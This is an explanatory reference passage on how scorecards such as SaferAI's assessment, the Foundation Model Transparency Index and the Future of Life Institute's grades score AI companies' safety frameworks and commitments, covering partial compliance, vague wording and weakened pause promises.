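| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% | 11% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% | 5% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% | 8% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% | 7% |
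| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% | 5% |

The overall scores range from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. No company reached 50% in any dimension.

Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI depends on how SaferAI calculated the total, so the two companies are best treated as tied. If companies were ranked by their lowest score, OpenAI would lead 28% to 21%. If SaferAI had left out governance, as it did in 2024, OpenAI would average 33% and Anthropic 29%.

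G42's third place also depends on its governance score. On the other three dimensions alone, it would come fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. This is a good reason to check the published reasoning for G42's score, though it doesn't show that the score is wrong.

A company with a low total can still have the highest score on an individual criterion. Cohere came last overall but scored 75%, the highest of any company, for giving priority to the most severe and likely risks. Amazon scored 18% overall but 74% for its measures to keep models secure, also the highest of any company. A company looking for an example to copy would do better to look up the top scorer on each criterion than to read the overall leader's framework.

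Stelling and colleagues measure this with the *peer ceiling*, the score a company would get if it matched the best company on every criterion. It is 54%, three times the median. By dimension, it ranges from 39% for risk analysis and evaluation to 75% for governance, where the median is 20%. Governance may have the highest ceiling because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while good ways to measure the risks of advanced AI are still under development.

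The peer ceiling helps answer the claim that a standard is unrealistic, because every practice that counts towards it has already been written down by at least one company. But it is probably a little too high. It uses the best of twelve scores on each criterion, so scores that were too generous can raise it without being offset by scores that were too harsh. It also doesn't show that one company could adopt all the practices at once.

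### Promises and outside standards

Stelling and colleagues selected the twelve companies because each had published a framework, so all twelve had kept at least one promise. Cohere and Anthropic would each get a 1 on a yes/no indicator for publication, which is consistent with Cohere's 8% and Anthropic's 34%.

SaferAI's benchmark comes from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Campos and colleagues. The framework combines AI companies' existing practices with those of industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Under it, a company decides what level of risk is tolerable, works out how harm could occur, and adds safeguards until the remaining risk is below that level. Stelling and colleagues call the resulting criteria aspirational rather than a description of what the AI industry can currently achieve.

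Many of these criteria go further than the Seoul commitments. For example, no company scores above 10% for expressing its risk tolerance as a product of probability and severity. Under the Seoul commitments, companies can define their thresholds by capabilities instead, so a company can score zero on this criterion without breaking its promise. The companies also promised to assign people and resources to safety, but not to appoint an executive risk officer, and the median score on that criterion is 0%.

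Other criteria are much closer to the promises. Paragraph IV covers what a company will do if a model reaches a threshold, and SaferAI's nearest criterion is a policy of halting development until safeguards are good enough. Four companies score 50% on it and the other eight score 25% or less. xAI is among the four, although it says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Low scores suggest that companies have kept paragraph IV poorly, but a scorer would need to check the paragraph's wording to be sure. A reader who wants to know about the promises would need to compare each of the 65 criteria with them in this way.

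The comparison with nuclear power and aviation is debatable. Those industries developed their practices over decades and learned from accidents, while AI companies have to prepare for harms that have not happened yet. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they point out that some harms from AI could be irreversible, which would leave no chance to learn from accidents. SaferAI has argued that early estimates of nuclear risk were poor and improved because experts published them and others criticised them. That history is a good reason to expect AI companies to attempt such estimates now, though less of a reason to expect any of them to score near 100% soon.

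Scorecards with different formats often have different benchmarks as well. The scorecards discussed so far include every combination:

| Benchmark | Yes/no indicators | Graded scale |
|---|---|---|
| The company's promise | White House scorecard: average 53% | Future of Life Institute's 2025 sheet on the Seoul commitments: categories such as "substantially implemented" |
| An outside standard | Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025: average 41% | SaferAI's assessment of frameworks: median 18% |

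The two scorecards differ in more than format, so the gap between 53% and 18% doesn't show that graded scales are much harsher than yes/no indicators. One scorecard measures companies against commitments they agreed to, and the other against practices in much older industries. They also cover different companies and use different kinds of evidence. To isolate the effect of format, a study would need to score the same items in both formats, using the same evidence.

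Two scorecards can disagree even when both use percentages. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their narrower focus. Meta's framework is more explicit than Google DeepMind's about how harm could occur and how the company will monitor models after release. Other assessments also consider a company's safety research and the documents it publishes with its models.

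### Letter grades

The Future of Life Institute uses the most familiar graded scale, letter grades, and converts them into numbers from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the overall grades in July 2026 were a C+ for Anthropic and a C for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Readers usually interpret a C by what it means in school, where it is often good enough to pass.

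Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) had earlier tried to give the letters a fixed meaning in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, written when only four companies had published a framework. The rubric grades frameworks from A to F using seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make them more concrete. Two criteria concern effectiveness: whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it (credibility) and whether it allows for uncertainty (robustness). Three concern whether the company will follow it: how hard the commitments are to meet (feasibility), how likely the company is to comply (compliance), and whether the staff responsible have the power to do their jobs (empowerment). The last two are transparency and external scrutiny.

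These criteria are broader than SaferAI's and closer to what most people want to know. Credibility, for example, does not depend on current best practice. Alaga and colleagues accept that the ideal framework might forbid a company from training any frontier model until it could formally verify that the model was safe, so a framework that followed every current recommendation could still get a poor grade.

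However, the criteria are much harder to apply. Stelling and colleagues object that a criterion such as robustness does not specify which practices would satisfy it. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem and say that companies may struggle to turn their grades into improvements. They also acknowledge that different graders may score inconsistently, and that the rubric weights all seven criteria equally although they probably are not equally important.

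Each of the six tiers describes how far a framework satisfies a criterion, how much it could improve, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. For an A, the effort is "clearly commensurate with the stakes", for a B it "appears" commensurate, and for a C it is "just short of" commensurate. For a D it is "not" commensurate, for an E "clearly not", and for an F "far from" it. Alaga and colleagues doubt that graders could reliably tell all six tiers apart. Two careful readers could easily disagree about whether a company's effort is "not" or "clearly not" enough. The parts of a description can also conflict. A framework might satisfy the core of a criterion, as in a C, but have major areas for improvement, as in a D.

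Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric. Researchers could grade frameworks in a survey. Experts could grade them, discuss their reasons at a workshop and then revise their grades, a method known as a Delphi study. Or an auditor could grade them with access to confidential information and key staff. The audit would most resemble the site visits that software appraisers made, and it would be the best way to judge compliance and empowerment, which are hard to judge from a published document.

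Nobody appears to have used the rubric to grade real frameworks. The paper's only grades are samples for five imaginary frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues describe the rubric as a proposal that its authors did not apply. The Future of Life Institute's grades come from its own index, so Anthropic's C+ does not mean that the company's effort falls just short of what the stakes require.

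## Scoring partial compliance

A company that publishes clear risk thresholds without explaining how it chose them has kept only part of paragraph II. A graded scale can give it an intermediate score, but a yes/no indicator gives it the same score as either a company that did everything or one that did nothing, depending on where the passing bar is set.

Partial compliance is common. When Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's framework on 65 criteria, it got 0% on twelve and 100% on one. The other 52 scores fell in between, and a yes/no scorecard would have had to round each of them to a yes or a no.

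### Rounding half-points

In the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Bommasani and colleagues usually rounded up when they judged that a company had earned something like half a point. They also read companies' documents generously in unclear cases, and they accept that some scores may be higher than the documents justify.

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same standard in the next edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, so that the two sets of results would be comparable. They say they may round half-points down in future, which they expect to require more transparency from companies and possibly to make the grading more consistent.

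The claim that rounding half-points down makes scoring more consistent is plausible. Checking a disclosure against a list for anything missing is easier than judging whether it covers about half of what the indicator requires, which is what scorers have to do if half-points round up. Even with rounding down, someone would still have to decide how much detail counts as complete.

The way partial compliance is scored can change a company's total substantially. A company that passes 40 of 100 indicators, fails 40 and is halfway on the other 20 would score 60 if half-points were rounded up, 50 with half credit and 40 if they were rounded down. The index publishes only 0s and 1s, so the total doesn't show how many points were rounded up from halves.

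Even with rounding up, a company that falls well short of halfway on an indicator gets no point. In 2024, AI21 Labs answered the indicator on who created its training data by noting that most internet users are from industrialised countries, wealthy, younger and male. Several companies said they paid data workers more than the local minimum wage but did not give the wages. Bommasani and colleagues considered such disclosures useful but not enough for a point. A patient reader can find these cases identified in the companies' published reports.

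### Withheld, missing and not applicable

A company can also respond to an item by openly declining to provide the information. The 2023 index gave points for this because it measures transparency rather than good conduct.

OpenAI's score rose by one point between 2023 and 2024 because it acknowledged something it could not do. Only one of its disclosures had changed. It explained that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-generated text because the tool was inaccurate, and that its commitments for now covered audio and visual content. This implied that it could not detect text written by GPT-4. Giving a point for this admission seems fair in a transparency index, but it would make little sense on a scorecard of promises if the company had promised to develop the tool.

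An explanation did not always earn credit. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, said it could not share its training data with outsiders because German copyright law required it to delete the data after use, but it still got zero on both indicators for access to training data. Presumably this is because those indicators measure whether outsiders can obtain the data. The joint entry from Hugging Face, ServiceNow and their BigCode project earned the only two points on these indicators.

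Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2023 that companies could exploit this lenient scoring. A company could raise its score without telling the public much, either by announcing that it does not share certain information and giving a reason, or by adding minor details on the easiest indicators.

The exceptions in paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments may cover a company that withholds its security arrangements and explains why, but a scorer has no reason to think they apply to a company that says nothing. An explanation is not evidence that the arrangements exist, though, so it shouldn't earn the point for having them. A scorer would do better to record "withheld, with a reason" separately from both yes and no.

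Some indicators do not fit every company. Several developers asked the 2024 team to mark certain indicators "not applicable" because of their business model. For example, some sell mainly to other businesses and tend to give information directly to their customers rather than to the public. Bommasani and colleagues say binary scoring prevented them from considering a "not applicable" score.

The seven indicators on data labour, which cover the people who produce or label training data, show this effect. The average score on them was 50%, but it falls to 36% without the three entries (Microsoft, Mistral and the joint BigCode entry) that had stated they used no data labour from outside their own organisations. Both averages are possible only if each of the three received all seven points. Indicators that barely applied to them therefore counted as full successes, which made the industry look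 more open about its data workers than it was.

The BigCode entry came first in 2024 with 85 points. If the seven indicators did not apply to it, there are three ways to calculate its score:

| Treatment of the seven indicators | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as yes | 85 out of 100 |
| Leave them out | 78 out of 93, or 84% |
| Count them as no | 78 out of 100 |

Leaving out items that do not apply seems fairest, and here it lowers the score by only one percentage point. A company with 50 points out of 100, seven of them by default, would drop further, from 50% to 46% (43 out of 93). But leaving items out would also give companies a reason to claim that difficult items do not apply to them, so the scorer would have to check each claim.

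Information can also be missing for different reasons. Some developers told the 2024 team that they had the information but withheld it because of legal exposure or trade secrets. Others did not have it, and producing it would have been costly. In a few cases an outside party held it, such as the company's computing provider. The indicator scores zero in all three cases, although only the first involves a decision to keep something secret.

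### Splitting an item into parts

The index handles partial compliance mainly by splitting a complex indicator into several simple ones. Anthropic suggested this in 2025 when it scored zero on an indicator despite disclosing part of the required information.

The 2023 index, for example, splits openness about data labour into seven indicators. They cover whether a company discloses where it uses human labour, who employs the workers, where they live, what they earn, what instructions they receive, how they are protected and which third parties are involved. Hugging Face passed six of the seven, Meta and Anthropic two each, OpenAI and Stability AI one each, and the other five developers none. If a single indicator had required about half of these disclosures, Hugging Face would have passed and the other nine companies would all have scored zero.

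The separate scores also show what each company disclosed. Meta and Anthropic both got the point for instructions, but Meta's other point was for its use of human labour and Anthropic's was for wages.

Splitting can also show where companies tend to stop. In 2024, 12 of the 14 developers described their models' risks and eight demonstrated them. Only five had evaluated their models for unintentional harm such as bias, and four for intentional harm such as disinformation. Bommasani and colleagues observe that developers sometimes disclose only the least burdensome information in an area. In the 2025 edition, the large companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that major companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

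However, splitting an item changes its weight, because the index's total is an unweighted sum. In 2023 and 2024, training data had ten indicators, data labour and risks had seven each, and user feedback had three. Data labour therefore counted as much as risks and more than twice as much as user feedback, which readers can't see from the total alone.

The change in weight can reverse a ranking. Suppose a scorecard has one item each for risk thresholds, testing and public reporting. One company fully meets the items on testing and reporting but has no thresholds, while another fully meets only the item on thresholds. The first company leads two points to one. If the scorer splits the thresholds item into four, the second company leads four points to two, although neither company has changed what it does.

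A simple solution is to fix a topic's weight before splitting it. In the example, each of the four parts would be worth a quarter of a point, and the first company would still lead by two to one. SaferAI's method does this when it splits the definition of a company's risk tolerance into three criteria, for whether the company states the tolerance in words, attaches probabilities to it, and expresses it fully in numbers. Meta scored 75%, 10% and 0% on these, for an average of 28%. The group is worth 7% of the overall score, and that wouldn't change if SaferAI split it into six criteria.

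Even with fixed weights, one omission can count twice. A company that attaches no probabilities to its risk tolerance also cannot have expressed it fully in numbers, so it fails two of the three criteria. Separate criteria work best when a company could meet each one without meeting the others.

Bommasani and colleagues say they may split more indicators because companies have misread some of them. Clearer wording would help, but the index has had 100 indicators in every edition. If it stays at 100, each split will give one topic more weight and another less.

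### What 25% and 50% mean

A graded scale gives partial compliance its own score, but that score is easy to misread. On SaferAI's scale, 50% means a structured approach with important gaps, not that a company has met half of the criterion's requirements. A score of 25% means some evidence of thought with little detail.

Companies that score 50% on the same criterion can have very different gaps. Four companies scored 50% on whether they had precisely defined their safeguards against misuse for every risk threshold. G42 describes its safeguards in detail for three of its four capability levels, but not for the highest. Anthropic gives details for one level of protection and only broad aims for the next one up. Google DeepMind lists measures it might use. OpenAI gives some detail about possible safeguards for one of its two capability levels, but doesn't commit to them.

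The missing part of a framework may also matter more than the rest. G42's framework covers three of four levels, and the gap is at the fourth, where a model would be most dangerous. If most of the risk comes from that level, it covers much less than half of what people are worried about. SaferAI's score doesn't show this, so a reader has to look at the published reasoning.

Scores of 25% vary as much. Cohere got 25% on having an executive risk officer because its chief executive delegates authority over risk to its chief scientist. Meta got 25% on monitoring risks outside the company for acknowledging that the cost of misusing AI may become less of a barrier. Both are a start, but Cohere describes an existing arrangement while Meta makes an observation, so their equal scores don't represent equal amounts of any one thing.

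Averaging the scores treats two scores of 25% the same as one of 50% and one of 0%. It can also hide the absence of one practice behind a strong score for another. OpenAI scored 45% for oversight, the average of 90% for having a board committee that oversees risk and 0% for having an oversight body outside the board. G42 had the highest score of any company for decision-making, 54%, although it scored 0% for naming the people responsible for each risk.

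### The same scores at two bars

An invented example shows how much the format can matter when two firms are scored on ten equally weighted criteria. Firm A scores 50% on all ten, while Firm B scores 100% on four and 0% on six. When these scores are converted to yes/no, a criterion counts as a yes if its score reaches a set threshold.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 50% | 40% |
| Yes answers with the bar at 50% | 10 | 4 |
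| Yes answers with the bar at 75% | 0 | 4 |

Firm A's average score is somewhat higher than Firm B's. Firm A gets a perfect score if the threshold for counting a commitment as met is 50%, but zero if it is 75%. Firm B gets four points at either threshold because it has no partial scores.

The average and the yes/no scores are more closely related than they look. Let P₅₀ be the share of criteria that pass with the bar at 50%, P₇₅ the share that pass at 75%, and so on. For scores on SaferAI's seven levels, the average is:

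S = 0.10 P₁₀ + 0.15 P₂₅ + 0.25 P₅₀ + 0.25 P₇₅ + 0.15 P₉₀ + 0.10 P₁₀₀

Each multiplier is the distance from one level to the next. Firm A passes everything at the first three bars and nothing at the others, so it scores 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 50%. Firm B passes 40% of the criteria at every bar, so it scores 40%. An average therefore combines the yes/no results at all the possible bars. This avoids choosing a single bar, but it requires giving each bar a weight. On SaferAI's scale, the bars at 50% and 75% together have half the weight.

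Neither yes/no indicators nor maturity scales can show which firm is safer, because that depends on whether half-meeting a commitment achieves half its purpose. An incomplete report on a model's risks is still useful to its readers, but half the security needed to protect a model from theft may achieve very little, because a thief can use any route left open. It would make sense to give credit for partial reporting and set a high threshold for security, rather than use one rule for every item.

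The format also affects what a firm has most reason to improve. If the bar is at 75%, Firm A gains nothing from small improvements across all ten criteria and would do better to focus on the few that are easiest to raise to the bar. Firm B gains nothing from starting on the six practices it lacks. If maturity levels were averaged instead, both kinds of progress would raise the score, provided they were large enough to reach the next level.

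### Converting SaferAI's scores

Real scores can change order in the same way. The table below converts three companies' scores on SaferAI's four equally weighted decision-making criteria to yes/no. Stelling and colleagues published only the percentages, so the conversion is this reference's own calculation.

| Criterion | Anthropic | Microsoft | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owners for each key risk | 50% | 75% | 50% |
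| Risk committee at management level | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Protocols for go/no-go decisions | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Escalation procedures for incidents | 50% | 0% | 75% |
| Average | 44% | 38% | 44% |
| Yes answers with the bar at 50% | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Yes answers with the bar at 75% | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The order changes with the scoring method. Microsoft is last on the average and with the bar at 50%, but first with the bar at 75%. Its framework makes named senior executives responsible for managing risks and sets clear criteria for releasing a model, but it has no adequate procedure for escalating an incident. Anthropic and Nvidia cover three of the four subjects, though mostly with gaps. Anthropic, for example, has an officer responsible for its framework but does not specify whether that person owns all the risks or only advises on them.

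Four criteria are a small sample, and these three companies are an unusually clear example. Another calculation for this reference applies the same two bars to all 65 criteria and adds OpenAI and G42. The counts weight all criteria equally, while the overall scores use SaferAI's weights.

| Company | SaferAI's overall score | Yes answers with the bar at 50% | Yes answers with the bar at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
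| Anthropic | 34% | 29 | 11 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 23 | 11 |
| G42 | 24% | 18 | 7 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13 | 9 |
| Nvidia | 16% | 12 | 3 |

Across the full set of practices, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia rank in the same order at the 50% and 75% thresholds, unlike on decision-making, where the order reverses. But at 75%, Anthropic's lead of six over OpenAI disappears. Microsoft also overtakes G42, because most of Microsoft's practices that reach 50% also reach 75%, while most of G42's do not.

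These counts only approximate what a real yes/no scorecard would produce. A scorer who has to answer yes or no may read the evidence differently from one who can choose 50%, and a team that rounds half-points up would probably pass some practices that SaferAI scored at 25%. But the conversion keeps the companies, criteria and evidence the same, so the changes between the last two columns come entirely from the bar. A scorecard that published only one of those columns would put either G42 or Microsoft ahead, and its readers couldn't tell that the order depended on the bar.

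## Scoring vague and discretionary language

Before scorers can judge how much of a practice a company has adopted, they must work out what it has committed to. Safety frameworks often leave this unclear because a key word is undefined, the company can choose not to act, or it has yet to write a plan it promised.

### Imprecise, optional and deferred wording

An *imprecise term* makes it hard to tell when a promise applies or what would satisfy it. For example, Stelling and colleagues found that Meta aims to reduce risk to "moderate levels" but does not define "moderate" in its framework. OpenAI defines "severe harm" more clearly, as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anyone could tell whether a disaster met that definition, but OpenAI does not say what probability of such a disaster it would consider unacceptable.

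An *optional action* is one the company can skip even when the conditions for it are clear. For example, Google DeepMind's safety cases (its arguments that a model's risk is acceptable) "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". This promise cannot be broken, because the sentence is true whether or not the company updates the safety cases. Such wording is discretionary, as are phrases like "where relevant" and "as deemed appropriate".

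A *deferred action* is one the company promises to work out later. Anthropic, for example, said it was developing "plans to audit and assess" its security programme. The commitment may be sincere and firm, but outsiders cannot judge the plans until they exist.

An imprecise term needs a definition, an optional action needs "will" instead of "may", and a deferred action needs a deadline, which could be a level of capability rather than a date. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all describe work on safeguards against losing control of a model, but do not make clear whether the safeguards must be ready before models approach the critical level.

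Some sentences have more than one of these problems. xAI says it "may" shut a system down if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", so the trigger is imprecise and the action is optional. Discretion can also come from another part of the document. OpenAI commits to halting development at its highest thresholds, but elsewhere gives its leadership all final decisions, including whether to accept the risks that remain. Anthropic's framework said that the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy "will make the ultimate determination". A scorer who looked only for "may" would miss that this sentence gives two people discretion, because it uses "will".

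### Tightening a yes/no definition

A yes/no indicator cannot give partial credit for a vague commitment, so its definition has to specify how vague a commitment can be and still count as a yes. The first Foundation Model Transparency Index scored unclear documents generously, and some companies earned points for providing very little information.

For example, until 2025 a company passed the capabilities indicator if it gave "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues say that earlier editions gave points for disclosures that were not useful, such as describing a language model as capable of "text generation", which is true of every language model. The 2025 edition requires companies to list the capabilities they specifically optimised for in post-training, the later stage of training that refines how a model behaves. Seven of the 13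 companies passed.

The new definition excludes "text generation" as an answer, but it also excludes some informative answers. Stanford CRFM acknowledged that Anthropic described its models' capabilities in several ways, but gave it a zero because none of the descriptions covered what Anthropic had optimised for. The indicator now measures whether a company discloses the capabilities it optimised for, which is narrower than whether the public knows what a model can do.

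Google's zero is harder to defend. Google wrote that "post-training optimizations for specific capabilities" had improved its model across the board, and then listed "capability-specific wins" in areas including code, factuality and multilingual use. Stanford CRFM decided that this described where the model had improved, not what Google had optimised for. However, the index's own example of a passing answer gives much the same list (coding, factuality, languages other than English and tool use), introduced by the words "We focus on". A stricter definition changed which cases were difficult to score but did not eliminate them.

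Another change in 2025 worked better. The index had never been clear about what made a company's test results reproducible by outsiders, so Wan and colleagues now require the company to release its code and prompts under an open-source licence. People may disagree with that standard, but they can check whether a company has released the code. Only AI21 Labs and IBM passed for their tests of capabilities. Anthropic replied that it used standard tests that anyone can find online, but it got a zero because it had not published its exact code and prompts.

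The 2025 changes tightened only some indicators. The indicator on where a model's users live still accepts a disclosure that is "potentially incomplete or vague", provided it is meaningful and broken down by country. This seems reasonable, since a rough list of countries is useful, unlike a rough threshold for stopping a release. The equivalent change to a scorecard of safety promises would be to score whether a company names a test result that would delay a release, rather than whether it describes its thresholds.

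### What a "may" costs on a graded scale

SaferAI's graded scale scores commitments that use "may" lower than those that use "will". Stelling and colleagues argue that one purpose of a framework is to settle, before a risk appears, what a company will do, so that staff, regulators and the public can examine the plan. Optional wording defeats this purpose. They make an exception for some criteria, on which a company can also earn credit by letting outside auditors check what it actually does.

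The discount has no fixed size. xAI's optional shutdown scored the same 50% as OpenAI's firm commitment to halt development. xAI also scored 50% for its response to emergencies, the same as Anthropic and G42, even though every step of its procedure is discretionary. Its more detailed description seems to have made up for the weaker wording. A score of 50% can therefore mean a detailed plan that the company might not follow or a firm promise with little detail. Regulators would want to know which, because they could enforce only the firm promise.

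Changes to a single company's framework show more clearly how the word "may" affects scores. xAI's February 2025 draft said it would notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, while the August version says "we may notify". Similar changes throughout the document lowered its scores for outside checks on safeguards, auditing, emergency procedures and sharing information. Google DeepMind's score for monitoring its safeguards fell when "will be updated" became "may be updated". But the same revision also removed a list of the evidence that this monitoring should use, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of one word.

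### How Meta overtook Google DeepMind

The discount matters most when two companies have similar scores. SaferAI scored Meta just above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch scored Meta far below it. Stelling and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to Google DeepMind's heavier use of discretionary phrasing, and quote the sentence about updating its safety cases as an example.

That explanation accounts for only a small part of the change. Google DeepMind scored 20% on both scorecards, while Meta went from 5% to 21%, and marking down Google DeepMind's wording cannot have raised Meta's score. Most of the change must come from SaferAI's narrower focus on the frameworks.

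The discount could still have decided which company came first, because Meta's four dimension scores average 21.25% and Google DeepMind's average 20.5%. Slightly more lenient scoring of "may" could easily have reversed their order.

An imprecise term probably did at least as much to put Google DeepMind behind Meta. Google DeepMind scored only 10% for describing its risk tolerance in words, because it left "severe harm" undefined, while Meta scored 75%. Under SaferAI's weights, this criterion is worth about 2.3% of the total, so the difference put Meta 1.5 points ahead, twice its final lead. The sentence that Stelling and colleagues quote most directly affects the criterion for monitoring safeguards, but both companies scored 50% on it, even though Meta wrote that it "will" update its framework in response to what it observes.

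### Does the discount punish honesty?

A company might write "may" because it is being honest about what it doesn't know. Nobody yet has a proven way to control a highly capable model that works against its developers, so a firm promise to use a particular safeguard might be less truthful than a hedged one. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may be pragmatic when the technology is this uncertain.

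Some of their scores support the objection. Cohere explains that it leaves out risks such as AI systems copying themselves because the research is limited in its "methodological maturity and transparency". That reason is candid, whether or not it is a good one, but Cohere scored no more than 10% for justifying the risks it excludes. A company can also score well for a bold promise despite a poor record of keeping such promises. xAI scored 75% for its commitments to publish information about risks, although it had released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing the model and its test results.

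By contrast, Google DeepMind scored 50%, the highest of any company, for acknowledging that its safeguards against loss of control depend on assumptions about how a model will behave. A company can also commit firmly to a procedure for handling uncertainty without claiming to know the result. Anthropic's framework, for example, required it to decide in advance what evidence would show that a system was still within the accepted level of risk, and then to review the system regularly.

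The objection is much stronger when a company is uncertain about the science than when it is uncertain only about what it will choose to do. xAI can decide whether to notify the authorities without any new research, so uncertainty does little to explain why "immediately" became "may". A scorer could reasonably penalize "may" more heavily there than in a statement about which safeguard will work on a model that doesn't exist yet. SaferAI's published method doesn't make this distinction, although its scorers may sometimes have done so in practice.

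### Risk thresholds in both formats

Six companies appear in both the 2025 transparency index and SaferAI's study: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The table compares the index's indicator on risk thresholds with SaferAI's closest scores for three of these companies. The last column covers the whole dimension of risk analysis and evaluation.

| Company | Index: "Risk thresholds" | SaferAI: defining risk tolerance | SaferAI: thresholds in words | SaferAI: whole dimension |
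|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 16% | 50% | 28% |
| Anthropic | 1 | Below 10% | 50% | 21% |
| xAI | 0 | 13% | Below 50% | 21% |

The index puts Anthropic and xAI at opposite ends, while SaferAI gives them the same score for the dimension and puts xAI ahead on risk tolerance. xAI scored higher there because it quantified the harm from misuse that it wants to prevent, which is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic explained which capabilities would trigger stronger protections but was much less clear about how much risk it would accept. The index scores triggers for action, which favors Anthropic's approach.

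Seven of the index's 13 companies passed this indicator. Wan and colleagues name five of the six that failed, and xAI is the only one of those five in both studies. At least two of Amazon, Google and Meta must therefore have passed. On SaferAI's criterion for thresholds described in words, Meta scored 50%, Google DeepMind scored 25% and Amazon scored below 50%. So Amazon, Google or both passed the index's indicator with thresholds that SaferAI scored below 50%.

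The index can give a point to a company whose thresholds leave a lot to judgement, because the company only has to explain "in general terms" how it scores risks. According to Stanford CRFM, OpenAI earned the point with a disclosure saying that its decision about whether a model has reached a threshold "also reflects holistic judgment". A transparency index should reward OpenAI for being open about its process, but this reliance on judgement means that an outsider with all the test results could not be sure whether a model had reached a threshold.

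Anthropic's single point covers thresholds that differ widely in precision. The company and its critics could disagree about what it means to "significantly assist" someone, the phrase on which the threshold for weapons of mass destruction depends. Another threshold concerns a model that could speed up AI development so much that effective training compute, a measure of the resources behind a model, would grow as much in one year as in two average years between 2018 and 2024. That growth might be hard to measure, but the threshold is at least numerical. SaferAI scores thresholds in words and in numbers separately, and eight of the twelve companies it rated scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds.

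The two studies also used different evidence. The index's reports cover OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and xAI's Grok 3. They date from May and June 2025, with corrections until September. Scorers could use any public document, and OpenAI wrote its own report. SaferAI read only the companies' frameworks, and scored the August 2025 version of xAI's.

This matters most for xAI, whose February draft contained specific capability thresholds that the final version removed. The index may not have given credit for a draft, or the thresholds may not have met all its requirements. xAI's results could therefore differ between the two studies because of the date, the document or the standard. Both studies relied heavily on the companies' frameworks for OpenAI and Anthropic, so differences in the standard are a more likely explanation there.

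### When a pause commitment gets weaker

A promise to pause is probably the most important part of a framework, because it covers what happens if the safeguards are not good enough. In July 2026, according to Axios, the Future of Life Institute's outside reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping such promises. Axios also noted that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that its panel includes prominent advocates. However, Stelling and colleagues independently report that version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. The Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges the company to reverse this.

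The earlier version committed Anthropic to pausing the training of more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but it already contained an exception. If a competitor developed the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would be small. OpenAI's framework had a similar clause. Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a comparable model from a competitor could remove the obligation.

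A condition like this can weaken a commitment without being vague. "We will pause if our main competitors also pause" contains no "may" and no undefined danger level, but it is much weaker than "we will pause", so a scorer has to notice the condition as well as the verb. The table shows how adding the condition would affect the score on different items. The percentages are invented, although SaferAI did give Meta's policy on halting development 50%.

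| What the scorer asks | Firm promise to pause | Pause only if competitors do | Says it will not pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company disclose its policy on pausing? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does it commit to pausing in any circumstances? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Does it commit to pausing whatever competitors do? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| How strong is the commitment? (graded) | 75% | 50% | 0% |

The change does not affect a company's score on an indicator that measures disclosure, as in the first row. The 2025 index works in much the same way, since a company can earn the point for risk thresholds by saying that it does not use them. Under the second row, the score changes only if the company drops the promise completely. Under the third, the score drops when the company adds the condition, but a company that might still pause then scores the same as one that has ruled out pausing. The graded scale can separate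 all three positions, provided the scorers judge the change large enough to move the company down a level.

Even then, the change can have little effect on the overall score. If SaferAI's 65 criteria counted equally, a fall from 50% to 25% on one of them would lower a company's overall score by less than 0.4 percentage points. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth even though the reviewers named it among the four companies that had retreated on pausing. Meta may have really improved in other areas, but a reader who saw only the ranking would not know about the retreat.

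A change to a framework can also affect a different criterion from the one a reader would check. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify releasing a model by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models, which version 2.0 did not. Stelling and colleagues therefore lowered the framework's score for defining risk tolerance. This is a sensible place to record the change, but someone looking only at the score for halting development would miss it.

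Companies differ in how openly they make these changes. Anthropic published a long explanation for removing its commitment, while Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes by xAI and Google DeepMind. An explanation helps readers decide whether a company has learned something or given in to competition, but it does not make the remaining promise stronger. A score for the strength of the commitment should therefore fall whether or not the company explains the change.

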